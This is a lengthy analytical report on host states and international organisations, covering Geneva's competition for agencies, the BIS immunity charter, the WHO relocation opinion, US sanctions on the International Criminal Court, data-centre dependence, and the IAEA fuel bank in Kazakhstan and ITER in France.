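Switzerland now has to spend more to keep the international organisations it hosts. Swissinfo's *Rival cities vie to 'poach' international organisations from Geneva* reports a foreign ministry estimate that Geneva's international sector generates about CHF4 billion of economic activity a year. After the United States froze most foreign aid and withdrew from the World Health Organization (WHO), agencies cut jobs and began looking for cheaper cities. The WHO proposed moving some functions to Lyon, Unicef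 is moving hundreds of posts to Rome and other places, and the International Labour Organization plans to shift some staff to Turin.

Swiss officials say about 20 states, including Austria, are trying to profit from this. One official said some governments offer a sum of money for every person who moves. The officials had an incentive to sound alarmed because they had a budget to defend, but the agencies' own relocation plans support their account.

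The Swiss federal government responded with a CHF269 million package for Geneva. In March 2026 it also promised four UN bodies CHF70 million a year until 2028, partly to strengthen Geneva's role, although all four have their headquarters in New York, according to Swissinfo's *Suiza anuncia una partida anual de 76 millones de euros*.

Switzerland is also cutting spending elsewhere to pay for the army and a thirteenth monthly pension payment. The Federal Council has set funding at CHF122.3 million for 2028 to 2031 for three Geneva centres that work on security policy, mine clearance and the oversight of security forces. Blick's *Le Conseil fédéral coupe dans la Genève internationale* put the cut at CHF7.4 million. The upper house of parliament has also voted for savings that, together with the government's own, would roughly halve certain Swiss payments to environmental bodies. SRF's *Entlastungspaket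 27* cites a warning from the Federal Office for the Environment that this could push units of the UN Environment Programme out of Geneva.

Competition among hosts gives international organisations more leverage. A Geneva agency with an offer from Lyon can ask the Swiss for a cheaper building, whereas the United States can make delegates' lives difficult in New York because the UN is very unlikely to leave.

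### The bank that Switzerland may not seize

Switzerland's strongest promise to an international body predates the UN. In January 1930 several governments agreed to create the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel to handle Germany's reparations for the First World War. The BIS, which later became a bank for central banks, would hold large sums for states that had recently fought each other, so its founders had to address the risk that someone would seize the money.

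Paragraph 10 of the charter of the Bank for International Settlements (1930) makes the bank's property, and all deposits entrusted to it, immune "in time of peace and in time of war" from expropriation, requisition, seizure and confiscation. It also rules out restrictions on moving gold or currency into or out of Switzerland. The bank's statutes apply even where they contradict Swiss law, including laws that parliament passes later.

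The Swiss parliament could have put all that in an ordinary statute, but a later parliament could then have repealed it. So Switzerland also signed a convention with Germany, Belgium, France, Britain, Italy and Japan, promising not to repeal or amend the charter of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) without their agreement. The US Congress in 1987 and the Knesset in 2024 and 2025 passed laws that conflicted with existing commitments to the UN. The Swiss parliament could do the same to the BIS, but it would be breaking a promise to several governments much more powerful than the bank. Under the charter, disputes with Switzerland go to an arbitral tribunal for which the 1930 settlement had already provided.

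Argentina used this protection after it defaulted on its debts in 2001. Creditors who had refused its settlement offers were looking for Argentine assets abroad. In 2004 the government decided to move more than 99 per cent of its foreign currency reserves to the BIS, according to MercoPress (2012), although 10 to 15 per cent would have been normal for a state. Creditors tried to reach the money through the Swiss courts but lost in 2010, so the protection worked as written.

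Paragraph 10 did not protect a depositor who acted under duress, because it did not cover an instruction that looked valid. In March 1939, days after German troops occupied Prague, the BIS received an order in the name of the Czechoslovak central bank to transfer about 23 tonnes of gold, held in London, to the German central bank. The Czech directors had signed under threat, and the BIS carried out the order. No Swiss official had seized any assets.

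### Russian delegates in Vienna and Łódź

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) is the easiest case for testing whether neutrality helps delegates enter the host country. It is based in Vienna, and its 57 members include Russia, Ukraine and the United States.

Poland, a member of NATO, chaired the OSCE in 2022 and hosted the organisation's annual meeting of foreign ministers in Łódź that December. It refused to admit Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, saying that the Russian delegation should not include people under EU sanctions. Russia's ambassador to the OSCE attended instead. In February 2023 the OSCE's parliamentary assembly met in Vienna over the first anniversary of the invasion of Ukraine. Austria gave visas to the Russian delegation, most of whose members were under EU sanctions. Parliamentarians from about 20 countries had asked it not to, and the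 Ukrainian delegation boycotted the session.

Austria said it had to admit the delegates because it was the host state of the OSCE, not because it was neutral. It is an EU member and had backed the sanctions, but the EU's travel bans make an exception for a member state with legal duties as the host of an international organisation. The exception expressly covers the OSCE's host. Poland did not have Austria's standing obligation because it was only hosting a meeting.

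A year after the Łódź meeting, North Macedonia, a NATO member since 2020, chaired the OSCE and let Lavrov attend the ministers' meeting in Skopje. So a government does not need to be neutral to admit an unwelcome guest. The United States has a clear treaty duty as a permanent host and still turns people away. Hosts seem to honour a legal duty when they are also willing to take some criticism for doing so. Neutrality probably makes a government more willing, since its voters expect it to talk to everybody, but four cases are too few to tell how much.

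### Russia's complaint about Switzerland

Neutrality also depends on what other states believe. Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions against Russia on 28 February 2022, four days after the invasion. That August, Russia turned down a Swiss offer to represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, saying that Switzerland had lost its neutral status.

Russia's claim is legally weak. The 1907 rules on neutrality forbid a neutral state to join the fighting or let the warring armies use its territory, but they do not require it to trade with an aggressor. The claim still had an effect. In the summer of 2022, Russia objected to Geneva as the venue for UN-led talks on a new Syrian constitution, and the UN had to call off the next round, even though Switzerland had not excluded anyone.

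Switzerland's location is a more basic weakness, because even when a landlocked host agrees to admit delegates, their flights need permission to cross neighbouring countries' airspace. On 1 March 2022 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, was due to speak at UN meetings in Geneva. Switzerland had exempted diplomatic flights from its own airspace ban, but the EU states around it had closed their airspace to Russian aircraft, and he spoke by video.

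Small hosts are also exposed to decisions by the organisations' largest funders. The WHO cut staff in Geneva because the United States withdrew its funding, not because of anything Switzerland did. Basing an organisation in a neutral country prevents a large state from gaining leverage as its host, but that state can still exert pressure through the budget.

### The IMF's opposite rule

The states that founded the International Monetary Fund (IMF) deliberately tied the location of its headquarters to members' financial contributions. Article XIII of its Articles of Agreement places the principal office in the member with the largest quota, or share of the Fund's subscribed capital. That has always been the United States, so the Fund is based in Washington.

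The rule has some merit, because the largest shareholder has a lot to lose if the organisation stops working and so has less reason to harass the staff. The rule also provides for a move if economic power shifts. In 2017 Christine Lagarde, then the Fund's managing director, said that in ten years its head office might be in Beijing.

But any change in quotas needs 85 per cent of the votes, and the United States has more than 15 per cent, so it can block a change that would cost it the headquarters. It also has the most votes and controls entry to the country for delegates from members that disagree with it. That makes the rule a poor model for an organisation in which rivals have to take part on equal terms.

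### Moving out

An organisation that is unhappy with its host can leave, but not immediately. The leading case concerns the WHO's regional office in Alexandria, which Egypt had housed since 1949 at a nominal rent of ten piastres a year. After Egypt made peace with Israel in 1979, other Arab governments wanted the office moved out of the country. In May 1980 a regional committee voted 19 to 1, with only Egypt against, to recommend moving it to Amman as soon as possible. Seventeen Arab states then announced that they would boycott the office while it remained in Alexandria. The WHO's members adopted an American proposal to ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion before deciding.

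The argument was about section 37 of the 1951 agreement between Egypt and the WHO, which let either side ask to revise the agreement and, if talks failed for a year, end it on two years' notice. Supporters of moving the office said that "revise" meant amending particular clauses, and that an agreement on immunities did not fix where the office had to be. Their opponents said that the word also covered ending the whole agreement, because the section was meant to stop either side from withdrawing suddenly.

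In *Interpretation of the Agreement of 25 March 1951* (1980), the International Court of Justice declined to settle what section 37 meant and held that certain duties applied regardless. An organisation may choose its own seat, but it is not a "super-State" and must respect the obligations it has taken on. Because Egypt had hosted the WHO for over thirty years, the two had to cooperate in good faith. They had to consult each other about the conditions of any move, then negotiate arrangements that would do as little harm as possible to the office's work and to Egypt. Whichever side wanted the move had to give reasonable notice.

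The Court did not say how long the notice period should be. It pointed to section 37, to other host agreements with notice periods of six months or a year, and to the general law of treaties, which requires at least twelve months where a right to withdraw is only implied. It also observed that the WHO would need its immunities throughout the transition. The office stayed in Alexandria until it moved to Cairo two decades later.

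The same duties bind a host that wants an organisation to leave. Israel's formal letter of January 2025 gave UNRWA six days to leave East Jerusalem, three months after the Knesset passed the laws on which it was based. Even if the territory had been Israel's, that would have been short notice for an office that had been there for decades, and Israel's ban on contact with the agency ruled out consultation.

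Neutral hosts can also want an organisation to leave. In 2019 Austria's parliament called for the closure of KAICIID, a Saudi-backed centre for dialogue between religions, after protests over human rights in Saudi Arabia. The centre negotiated a headquarters agreement with Portugal and moved to Lisbon, as Vindobona reports. The move was roughly the orderly departure the Court had in mind, and it took years. Because moving is so slow, threatening to leave may help an organisation get a better building, but it is little use when a host refuses an urgently needed visa.

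### Geneva's bid for AI diplomacy

Switzerland is now trying to attract talks on artificial intelligence. In February 2026 its president, Guy Parmelin, announced in New Delhi that Geneva would host the next of the world AI summits that began in Britain in 2023. He called the city "the epicentre of multilateralism", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). In July Geneva hosted the first Global Dialogue on AI governance. Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reported that the Swiss minister Albert Rösti asked there for a process that also included people outside government. Swiss plans for data embassies, which would store other states' data under treaty protection, fit the same ambition.

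The Geneva AI Summit is due on 21 and 22 June 2027 at the Palexpo exhibition centre, back to back with the ITU's yearly AI for Good conference. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* gives its two priorities as AI that brings prosperity to all and AI that is trustworthy and safe. Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, is in charge of the summit, and the federal government plans to spend nearly CHF6 million on it, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

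Rösti calls Geneva the "natural home for this work", and he has a good case when it comes to meetings. About 185 countries already have missions in the city, so a small state can send someone who is already based there. But the CHF6 million pays for one conference, and the United Arab Emirates will host the next in 2028. The plans do not give Geneva a permanent AI organisation, and hosting the talks gives Switzerland no control over the companies and computers under discussion.

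The Host State Act may also fit this kind of event badly, because a conference can receive privileges and immunities only if most of its participants represent states or international bodies. The organisers expect companies, universities and civil society groups as well as governments, so they may have to treat the ministers' meeting as a separate conference for the Act to cover it.

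## The International Criminal Court in The Hague under US sanctions

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Its host, the Netherlands, wants it there and publicly defends it. Pressure on the Court comes from the United States, which has never joined it. Because the Court has never depended on American contributions, Washington could not pressure it by withholding funds, as it did with the WHO.

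The Court's members gave it privileges by treaty, and in 2007 it signed a headquarters agreement with the Netherlands. The United States is not a party to either agreement. The General Convention does not protect the Court because it is not a UN body.

### What the Netherlands owes the Court

The *Basic principles governing a headquarters agreement*, which the ICC's Assembly of States Parties approved before the negotiations, set out what the Dutch were to promise. Many of these promises match those the UN has, including police protection, freedom from currency controls, immunity from seizure for property "wherever located and by whomsoever held", and equal priority with essential government agencies when public services run short. The principles also bar the host from taking away any part of the premises and protect archived documents "in whatever form".

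A criminal court also needs visitors whom other organisations rarely invite, including victims, defence lawyers and witnesses who may have committed crimes themselves. The principles require the host to let them enter and leave freely and to issue any visas quickly and at no charge. Dutch authorities may not prosecute or detain them for anything they did before they arrived. Without that rule, police could arrest a former militiaman at the airport on his way to testify.

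The American measures since 2025 do not depend on the Netherlands breaking any of these promises.

### From one prosecutor to the whole Court

The United States objects to the Court prosecuting citizens of countries that have not consented to its jurisdiction. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the Court, but its treaty lets it try anyone for crimes committed on a member's territory. Palestine became a member in 2015, and in November 2024 the judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over the war in Gaza. The Court had also investigated the conduct of American troops in Afghanistan, another member, though Outlook India's *US Imposes Sanctions On ICC Hours After Former Judge Wins Nobel* (2026) describes that investigation as closed.

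Defenders of the Court answer that any state may try foreigners for crimes committed on its territory, and that member states have delegated this power to the Court. This argument is strong for an ordinary soldier but more contested for a serving prime minister, who would normally be immune from prosecution in foreign national courts.

The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14203*, signed on 6 February 2025, accused the Court of "illegitimate and baseless actions" against America and Israel. It declared a national emergency and authorised sanctions over attempts to investigate or prosecute Americans, or the citizens of allies that have not accepted the Court's jurisdiction. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) then added people to its sanctions list in stages.

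| Date | Added to the list | Court officials listed so far |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Prosecutor Karim Khan | 1 |
| June 2025 | Four judges | 5 |
| August 2025 | Two judges and both deputy prosecutors | 9 |
| December 2025 | Two judges | 11 |
| August 2026 | The Court's president and a senior trial lawyer | 13 |
| October 2026 | The Court itself | 13 |

The United States also sanctioned a UN human rights expert and three Palestinian rights groups. It tied many of the sanctions to particular decisions. Three of the four officials it sanctioned in August 2025 had worked on the Netanyahu and Gallant warrants, and the fourth on Afghanistan, according to JURIST's *US imposes new round of sanctions on ICC officials*. That December, Secretary of State Marco Rubio sanctioned two judges three days after they had voted with the majority to reject an Israeli appeal, and cited the vote as a reason,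 according to Common Dreams' *ICC Slams New US Sanctions on Judges as 'Flagrant Attack'* (2025).

On 13 July 2026 Rubio announced a campaign to "dismantle" the Court. The Zoryan Institute's *Rubio's threat to dismantle the International Criminal Court is doomed to fail* (2026) quotes the State Department's promise to "systematically disable the ICC's ability to operate", partly by pressing other governments to leave. Within weeks Venezuela and Chad said they would withdraw, bringing the number of withdrawals announced in a year to five, according to AP's *ICC slams US decision to sanction the court's president* (2026). That still left the Court with well over a hundred members.

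The US also expanded its stated reasons for the sanctions. Axadle's *US Announces Sanctions Against International Criminal Court President and Lawyer* reports that Rubio said the Court could threaten Americans who enforce immigration policy or attack boats suspected of carrying drugs. It also reports that President Trump said the campaign was meant to shield Netanyahu and others.

On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court as an institution. OFAC's *International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses* (2026) lists the Court with its street address in The Hague and its Dutch tax number. JNS's *US Sanctions Entire International Criminal Court in The Hague* (2026) quotes Rubio as saying, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC." He told allies that rely on American troops for their defence to rein in the Court.

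Three of the judges sued the administration in June. Human Rights Watch and three other groups filed their own suit on 11 August, in the federal court in New York where Judge Palmieri ruled in 1988 that the PLO mission could stay open. Palmieri based his ruling on an interpretation of an American statute that was consistent with the US headquarters treaty with the UN. The United States has no such treaty with the ICC, so the new plaintiffs have to rely mainly on American law, including their own constitutional rights.

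### How the sanctions reach The Hague

The sanctions bar "US persons" (American citizens, residents and companies) from giving the Court money, goods or services, and require them to freeze any of its property they hold. The ban also covers transactions that pass through the United States. If the Court pays a field office in dollars from a Dutch bank, the payment will usually go through an American bank, which must stop it unless a licence applies.

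The National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* describes two further risks for foreign companies. The US can penalise them for causing an American firm to break the rules, for instance by routing a payment through it. It can also add them to the sanctions list for giving the Court material support. A Dutch bank has no duty to obey the US Treasury, but it may drop the Court as a customer rather than risk losing access to dollars. Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026) warns that the Court could lose banking, technology and travel services in this way.

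The sanctions have already affected the targeted judges' daily lives. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian, lost her credit cards, which were issued by banks in the Netherlands and Canada, and Amazon's voice assistant stopped responding to her. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, says he cannot use Visa or Mastercard or order anything online if an American intermediary is involved.

The Court's headquarters agreement gives it little protection from US sanctions because it binds only the Netherlands and the Court. Dutch police would breach the agreement if they entered the Court's server room without permission, but an American supplier can cancel a subscription without entering the premises or involving any Dutch official. The agreement covers the Court's property "wherever located and by whomsoever held", but this does not protect an account in New York, since the United States is not a party to the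 agreement and has no duties under it. In disputes over UN visas, the United States has to explain how its conduct complies with the 1947 UN Headquarters Agreement, but it has made no similar commitment to the ICC.

The United States objects that the Court applies a treaty to Americans that their government never accepted, yet its own sanctions put pressure on banks in the Netherlands and France, whose governments oppose the sanctions.

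The Treasury did not cut everything off on 9 October. It issued four general licences, which are standing permissions to do things the sanctions would otherwise forbid:

- General License 13 covers ordinary operations, including members' contributions, salaries, rent and utilities, until 7 April 2027.
- General License 14 covers telecommunications, business software, cyber security, data storage and cloud services, with no end date.
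- General License 15 covers pensions, also with no end date.
- General License 16 covers the care of nine detainees, among them the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte, again with no end date.

The sanctions are in force and the broadest exception expires after 180 days, though many press reports described this as a six-month delay. According to a State Department fact sheet that Tulsa Today's *International Criminal Court Sanctions* (2026) reposted with its own commentary mixed in, the period gives member states time to show "meaningful progress" on American concerns, and Washington can adjust the licence in response. The licence is therefore itself a means of pressure, aimed as much at the governments that fund the Court as at the judges.

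The open-ended software licence seems odd given Rubio's talk of "crippling" the Court. Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), a Russian state agency's summary of a Dutch newspaper report, says that a State Department spokesperson attributed such exemptions to American economic and security interests. Peter Harrell, a sanctions specialist at Georgetown University, thinks Washington wanted to avoid giving Europeans another argument for leaving American technology. That seems the most likely explanation, because an American cloud company that suddenly cut off the Court would alarm the European ministries that use its services.

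None of the four licences covers people the United States has sanctioned individually. An American company may therefore keep hosting the Court's email but have no permission under these licences to serve the Court's president.

### The prosecutor's email

In 2025, after the United States sanctioned him, the Court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, lost access to his work email, which Microsoft provided. Press reports that May, citing Court staff, said that Microsoft had cancelled the account and that Khan had switched to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. According to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* (2026), Khan reported the loss and Microsoft denied the allegations.

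Microsoft issued a fairly narrow denial, saying it had never stopped or suspended its services to the Court. It also said it had been in contact with the Court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official being disconnected, which confirms that somebody disconnected him. The Court has said little in public about who did it.

Both accounts can be true. Microsoft could have kept serving the Court as a whole while one mailbox stopped working. A customer normally controls its own mailboxes, so the Court's administrators may have closed this one to protect the rest of the contract. If so, the sanctions worked without Microsoft having to cut anyone off. But this is a guess without a full account from the Court, and the episode does not show that an American company shut down an international court's email.

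The Court prepared for worse by holding emergency meetings about the possible loss of bank accounts and office software, and by paying salaries several months in advance. Cybernews says that it replaced Microsoft's office programs with openDesk, a German-made suite. Outlook India, relaying Reuters, says only that the Court had begun moving some office computers from Microsoft to open-source alternatives. The narrower account is safer, since large organisations seldom change all their software at once.

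The Court can keep running its copy of open-source software whatever happens to the supplier, because the licence lets anyone use and modify the code. This protects documents and email, but the Court still needs a bank to pay salaries.

### What the Netherlands and the EU can do

The headquarters agreement does not make clear how much the Netherlands must do about an American embargo. The clause on public services was written for services such as water and electricity, and a commercial cloud contract fits it badly. The principles also require the host to take the measures needed to prevent harm to the Court's "proper functioning". Read broadly, that could oblige the Netherlands to find the Court a bank if every commercial one refused. But the phrase appears in a paragraph about protecting the premises, so it is at least as natural to read it as covering only intruders and disturbances.

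European Commission spokesperson Siobhan McGarry said on 19 October 2026 that the Netherlands was "very, very much leading" the search for practical measures, but she would not say what they were (News, *EU weighs activating blocking statute to protect ICC from US sanctions*, 2026). A government could arrange payments through a public institution that does little dollar business, or help the Court buy from European suppliers. The Netherlands also joined seven other states, including Japan and Britain, in a statement supporting the Court.

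The EU has the strongest legal measure, its blocking statute. This 1996 regulation forbids people and companies in the EU to comply with foreign laws listed in its annex. Al-Haq's *Defending Justice* (2025) explains that the EU could add Executive Order 14203 to the annex. Al-Haq, a Palestinian rights group that the United States later sanctioned over its work with the Court, has a direct interest, but it describes the statute accurately. The EU has used the statute against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya, according to UNN's *The EU is in no hurry to protect the International Criminal Court* (2026).

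Supporters want the EU's blocking measures ready before the broad licence runs out. The chairs of five European Parliament bodies called for them in October (The Brussels Times, *European Parliament condemns US sanctions on International Criminal Court*, 2026), and Belgium has also called for them. Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, urges the Commission to act promptly. When the EU extended its blocking measures to the American sanctions on Iran in 2018, the Commission adopted the change on 6 June and it took effect on 7 August, after a period in which the Parliament and member governments could object. On that timetable, the Commission would have to decide by early February 2027 for the measures to take effect before the licence expires.

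The case for the statute is that European banks now face pressure only from the United States. A bank that keeps the Court as a client risks trouble there, but it faces no consequences for dropping the Court. The statute would make dropping the Court unlawful and let the bank tell Washington that it had no choice.

Experience with Iran suggests that the EU's blocking statute may not help the Court much. Large European companies, including the oil group Total, left Iran even though the statute forbade them to comply with US sanctions, because they valued the American market more. The statute might work better for the Court, a much smaller customer than Iran, because serving it costs a bank little and European governments care about it far more. But a bank could also quietly close the Court's account and lose very little. The statute also exposes companies to both EU and US penalties, and using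 it might provoke Washington into withdrawing the software licence.

These risks explain why governments that say they support the Court are hesitating. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, called the statute a "nuclear option" but asked Brussels to prepare it, according to Voice of Vienna's *Europe Moves to Protect ICC From US Measures*. EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026) reported on 9 November that Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, regarded it as a last resort and that the Commission had set no date. She had welcomed Washington's readiness to talk in an earlier statement for the EU, covered in The Brussels Times' *US sanctions spark new clash with EU over global justice system*.

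Talks may lead to an extension, but the American demand is hard for the member governments to meet. Although they can amend the Court's treaty or leave it, they cannot lawfully order judges to withdraw a warrant.

### Who runs the data centres

Moving to a local supplier helps only if one exists. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines how often American companies run data centres in other countries. The researchers searched for projects in 193 countries during 2024 by putting a standard question to Perplexity, an AI search tool, and then checking the sources by hand. They found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion in total, and recorded each project's operator and where that company had its headquarters. Few projects publish their number of chips, so the researchers used investment as a rough measure of computing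 capacity.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese, including in China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than one in five of the projects, but these include many of the biggest. They account for about three-quarters of the investment in projects whose operator Richardson and colleagues could identify, and 48 per cent of all the investment. Richardson and colleagues combined the second figure with an estimate that 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States, and concluded that American law might reach about 76 per cent of world capacity, through either the site or the company running it.

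The researchers stress that the figures are rough. Chinese projects are under-reported, and planned data centres may never open. The search question also included the phrase "partnerships with large companies", which could have favoured projects with famous American names. The 76 per cent figure is even less reliable, because it applies shares of announced investment to machines already running. It is reasonable to conclude that dependence on American operators is common and greatest in large AI projects, but the exact percentages are not reliable.

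A government's legal power over an operator also does not give it full control of the data centre. The United States can order an American company to stop serving a customer, and both the United States and China have laws that can make their companies hand over data stored abroad. But the host state still controls the land and the power supply, and could in principle put another operator in the building, although this would take time and the new operator would need the passwords, the software and people who know the system.

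Even a domestic operator would not entirely remove the dependence on the United States. All the AI projects for which Richardson and colleagues could find chip information used processors designed there, so Washington could restrict replacements through export controls. General License 14 leaves that possibility open, since it lets American firms keep serving the Court but does not authorise exports that other American rules forbid.

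## The IAEA fuel bank in Kazakhstan and the ITER reactor in France

Two nuclear projects have far more at stake on their hosts' land than most of the organisations in the earlier cases, which kept little there besides offices and files. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna owns 90 tonnes of uranium stored in eastern Kazakhstan. The ITER Organization is building a giant experimental fusion reactor in the south of France. An accident at either site could harm people living nearby, so both hosts regulate safety there, which also gives them the power to stop the work.

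### A reserve of last resort

Most nuclear power plants run on low-enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of the isotope uranium-235, which sustains the chain reaction, and enrichment plants raise that share to between 3 and 5 per cent. The same plants can also enrich uranium further for use in bombs, so many governments want few countries to have them. But a country without an enrichment plant has to buy enriched uranium from abroad, and its supplier may cut it off for political reasons.

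The fuel bank supplies uranium to IAEA members whose deliveries have stopped in exceptional circumstances and who cannot buy it on the market or get it any other way, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Russia agree on transit for LEU Bank*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-governmental organisation, proposed the bank in 2006. The investor Warren Buffett offered $50 million on condition that governments add $100 million, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010, and Kazakhstan offered to host it in July 2011.

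The bank holds up to 60 steel cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, enriched to about 4.95 per cent, which fuel factories turn into reactor fuel. Kazakhstanskaya Pravda, a Kazakh newspaper, reported in January 2026 that the full 90 tonnes would load one standard 1,000-megawatt reactor. The reserve could therefore help one customer through a crisis, but it could not replace a major supplier for long.

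### Ownership and custody

The IAEA and Kazakhstan signed their host state agreement on 27 August 2015, and it took effect on 31 January 2017. Its French text, the IAEA's *Accord entre l’Agence internationale de l’énergie atomique et le gouvernement de la République du Kazakhstan* (2017), separates ownership of the uranium from custody, meaning physical control. The IAEA has ownership and legal possession of the uranium, but it is kept in a Kazakh storage building on the site of the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen. A Kazakh company with a Kazakh licence handles the cylinders, and Kazakh authorities guard them.

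Kazakhstan pays for electricity, heating and its own staff at the fuel bank, and charges the IAEA one euro a year for storage. The IAEA pays for the uranium and its transport. If the power fails, Kazakhstan must give the bank the same priority as essential government bodies. The United States made the same promise to the UN in 1947.

Kazakh law applies to the bank unless the agreement provides otherwise, which it does on most of the points that would matter in a dispute over the uranium. IAEA property has much the same immunity from lawsuits, searches and seizure as the General Convention gives UN property. The agreement also has no general exception for national security, unlike Britain's 2024 agreement with the European Forest Institute.

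The uranium and the bank are inviolable, with three exceptions. Kazakh inspectors may enter to check safety, the operator may do the work in its contract with the agency, and Kazakh officials may act in an emergency or when there is a threat of one. The last exception is the easiest to interpret broadly, since a host can claim that almost any incident could become an emergency. Kazakhstan must ensure that the operator records each entry and reports it to the agency promptly.

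The IAEA can fit its own locks, seals and monitoring equipment, and its staff have access at all times, though Kazakhstan may escort them. The agency would therefore probably learn quickly if somebody moved a cylinder. It could not stop them, because the crane operators and armed guards on the site all work for the Kazakh side.

Kazakhstan has little to gain from taking the uranium. It is the world's largest uranium producer, and the bank's stock is less than a tenth of what the Ulba plant once stored for its own production, according to Kazakhstanskaya Pravda. A seizure would also ruin the reputation for nuclear restraint it has built since giving up the Soviet weapons on its soil. These incentives probably protect the uranium at least as well as the seals do.

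### Transit through Russia and China

The agreement obliges Kazakhstan not to obstruct the movement of the IAEA's property and exempts that property from export bans. The agency must send a list of the items at least 90 days before a planned shipment, and details of the route and transport at least 30 days before. Shipments must also meet nuclear safety rules, so a Kazakh regulator could still stop one it considered dangerous.

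But Kazakhstan can make promises only about its own territory, and it has no access to the open sea. A cylinder bound for a distant fuel factory has to cross at least one other country, which could refuse to let nuclear material in. In June 2015, two months before the host agreement, the IAEA signed a transit agreement with Russia covering uranium and equipment in both directions. According to a summary in the legal database FAOLEX, *Agreement between the Government of the Russian Federation and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, Russia must ensure safe transit, and its state nuclear corporation, Rosatom, is responsible for carrying it out. In 2018 the IAEA signed a transport contract with the Russian company Tenex.

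Nuclear Engineering International reported that China signed a similar agreement on 5 April 2017. Russia is one of the largest sellers of enriched uranium, so a country may need the bank because Russia has stopped supplying it. If the only route out crossed Russia, Russia could also hold up the replacement. With a second route through China, the uranium would be stuck only if both neighbours refused transit, though that could still happen to a customer on bad terms with both.

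Russia also keeps its own fuel reserve at Angarsk in Siberia, and the United States has one too. A country that cannot get fuel from the IAEA's bank might ask one of these governments, but it would then depend on a single state again.

### Ending the arrangement

The host agreement runs for ten years and renews automatically for another ten unless one side gives at least a year's notice. The first term ends in January 2027, so the deadline for stopping the renewal passed in January 2026. That May, the two sides signed a plan for cooperation from 2026 to 2036, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan showcases nuclear energy achievements at IAEA Conference* (2026). Neither side, then, had probably given notice.

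Either side can also end the agreement on a year's notice if the other commits a serious breach. Kazakhstan pays to move the bank abroad if its own breach is the cause, but the IAEA pays if Kazakhstan declines to renew. A government that wanted the bank gone would therefore save money by waiting for the end of a term instead of breaching the agreement. The IAEA would have at least a year to find another site for the 60 cylinders.

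Disputes go to three arbitrators. If one side has not named its arbitrator six months after the other did, the President of the International Court of Justice can choose one, so Kazakhstan could not block a case by not naming one, as the United States did in 1988. But six months is a long wait for a country running out of reactor fuel, and the tribunal would have no means of forcing the store open.

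In 2026 the bank came up in talks about Iran. RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center Of A Nuclear Deal* reported that Kazakhstan was under discussion as a custodian for Iran's uranium. The bank's host agreement covers uranium enriched to about 4.95 per cent, but Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, which is much closer to weapons grade. Putting that material under IAEA ownership in Kazakhstan would take a separate agreement, and probably a different building.

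### ITER's founding bargain

ITER is a joint project of China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Its reactor, at Cadarache in Provence, is a tokamak, a ring-shaped steel chamber. Magnets hold extremely hot gas inside it so that atomic nuclei fuse and release energy. The reactor is an experiment and will not supply electricity to the grid.

France takes part in ITER through the European Union and is not itself a party to the ITER Agreement, so ITER needed a separate headquarters agreement with the French government. The two signed it in November 2007, and it took effect in April 2008 after parliament approved it. The agreement gives the organisation privileges and immunities and makes the site inviolable. It also lets the two sides add protocols on how French inspectors can work there despite this.

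The founders had already accepted French safety rules. Article 14 of the ITER Agreement requires the organisation to "observe applicable laws and regulations of the Host state" on subjects including nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing and the environment. *Safety at ITER* (Poole, 2011) describes how an international organisation has therefore agreed to go through French licensing as an ordinary nuclear installation.

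France has good reason to want this control, because it will still have a radioactive building in Provence when the other members can leave. Poole notes that after the reactor has shut down and the organisation has deactivated it, France will take over the dismantling, the waste and the site, with money from ITER.

### The hold on assembly

France authorised the installation by decree in November 2012. A year later its nuclear safety regulator, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), set a "hold point" that required ITER to stop and obtain approval before assembling the tokamak inside the cryostat, the large steel vessel that surrounds it. World Nuclear News' *ITER tokamak assembly put on hold by regulator* explains that the critical step was welding together the first two of the reactor chamber's nine sections, because engineers regarded that weld as irreversible.

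ITER asked for approval on 1 February 2021 and expected to have it a year later. On 25 January 2022 the regulator refused in a three-page letter, ASN's *Demande d’engagement de l’assemblage des équipements du tokamak à l’intérieur du cryostat* (2022). It gave technical reasons:

- ITER now expected more neutrons over the reactor's life than the maximum that the design had to allow for.
- Its maps of radiation in the buildings did not show that workers would be safe, partly because they did not properly account for steel and other materials becoming radioactive over time.
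- It had not finished designing the shielding.
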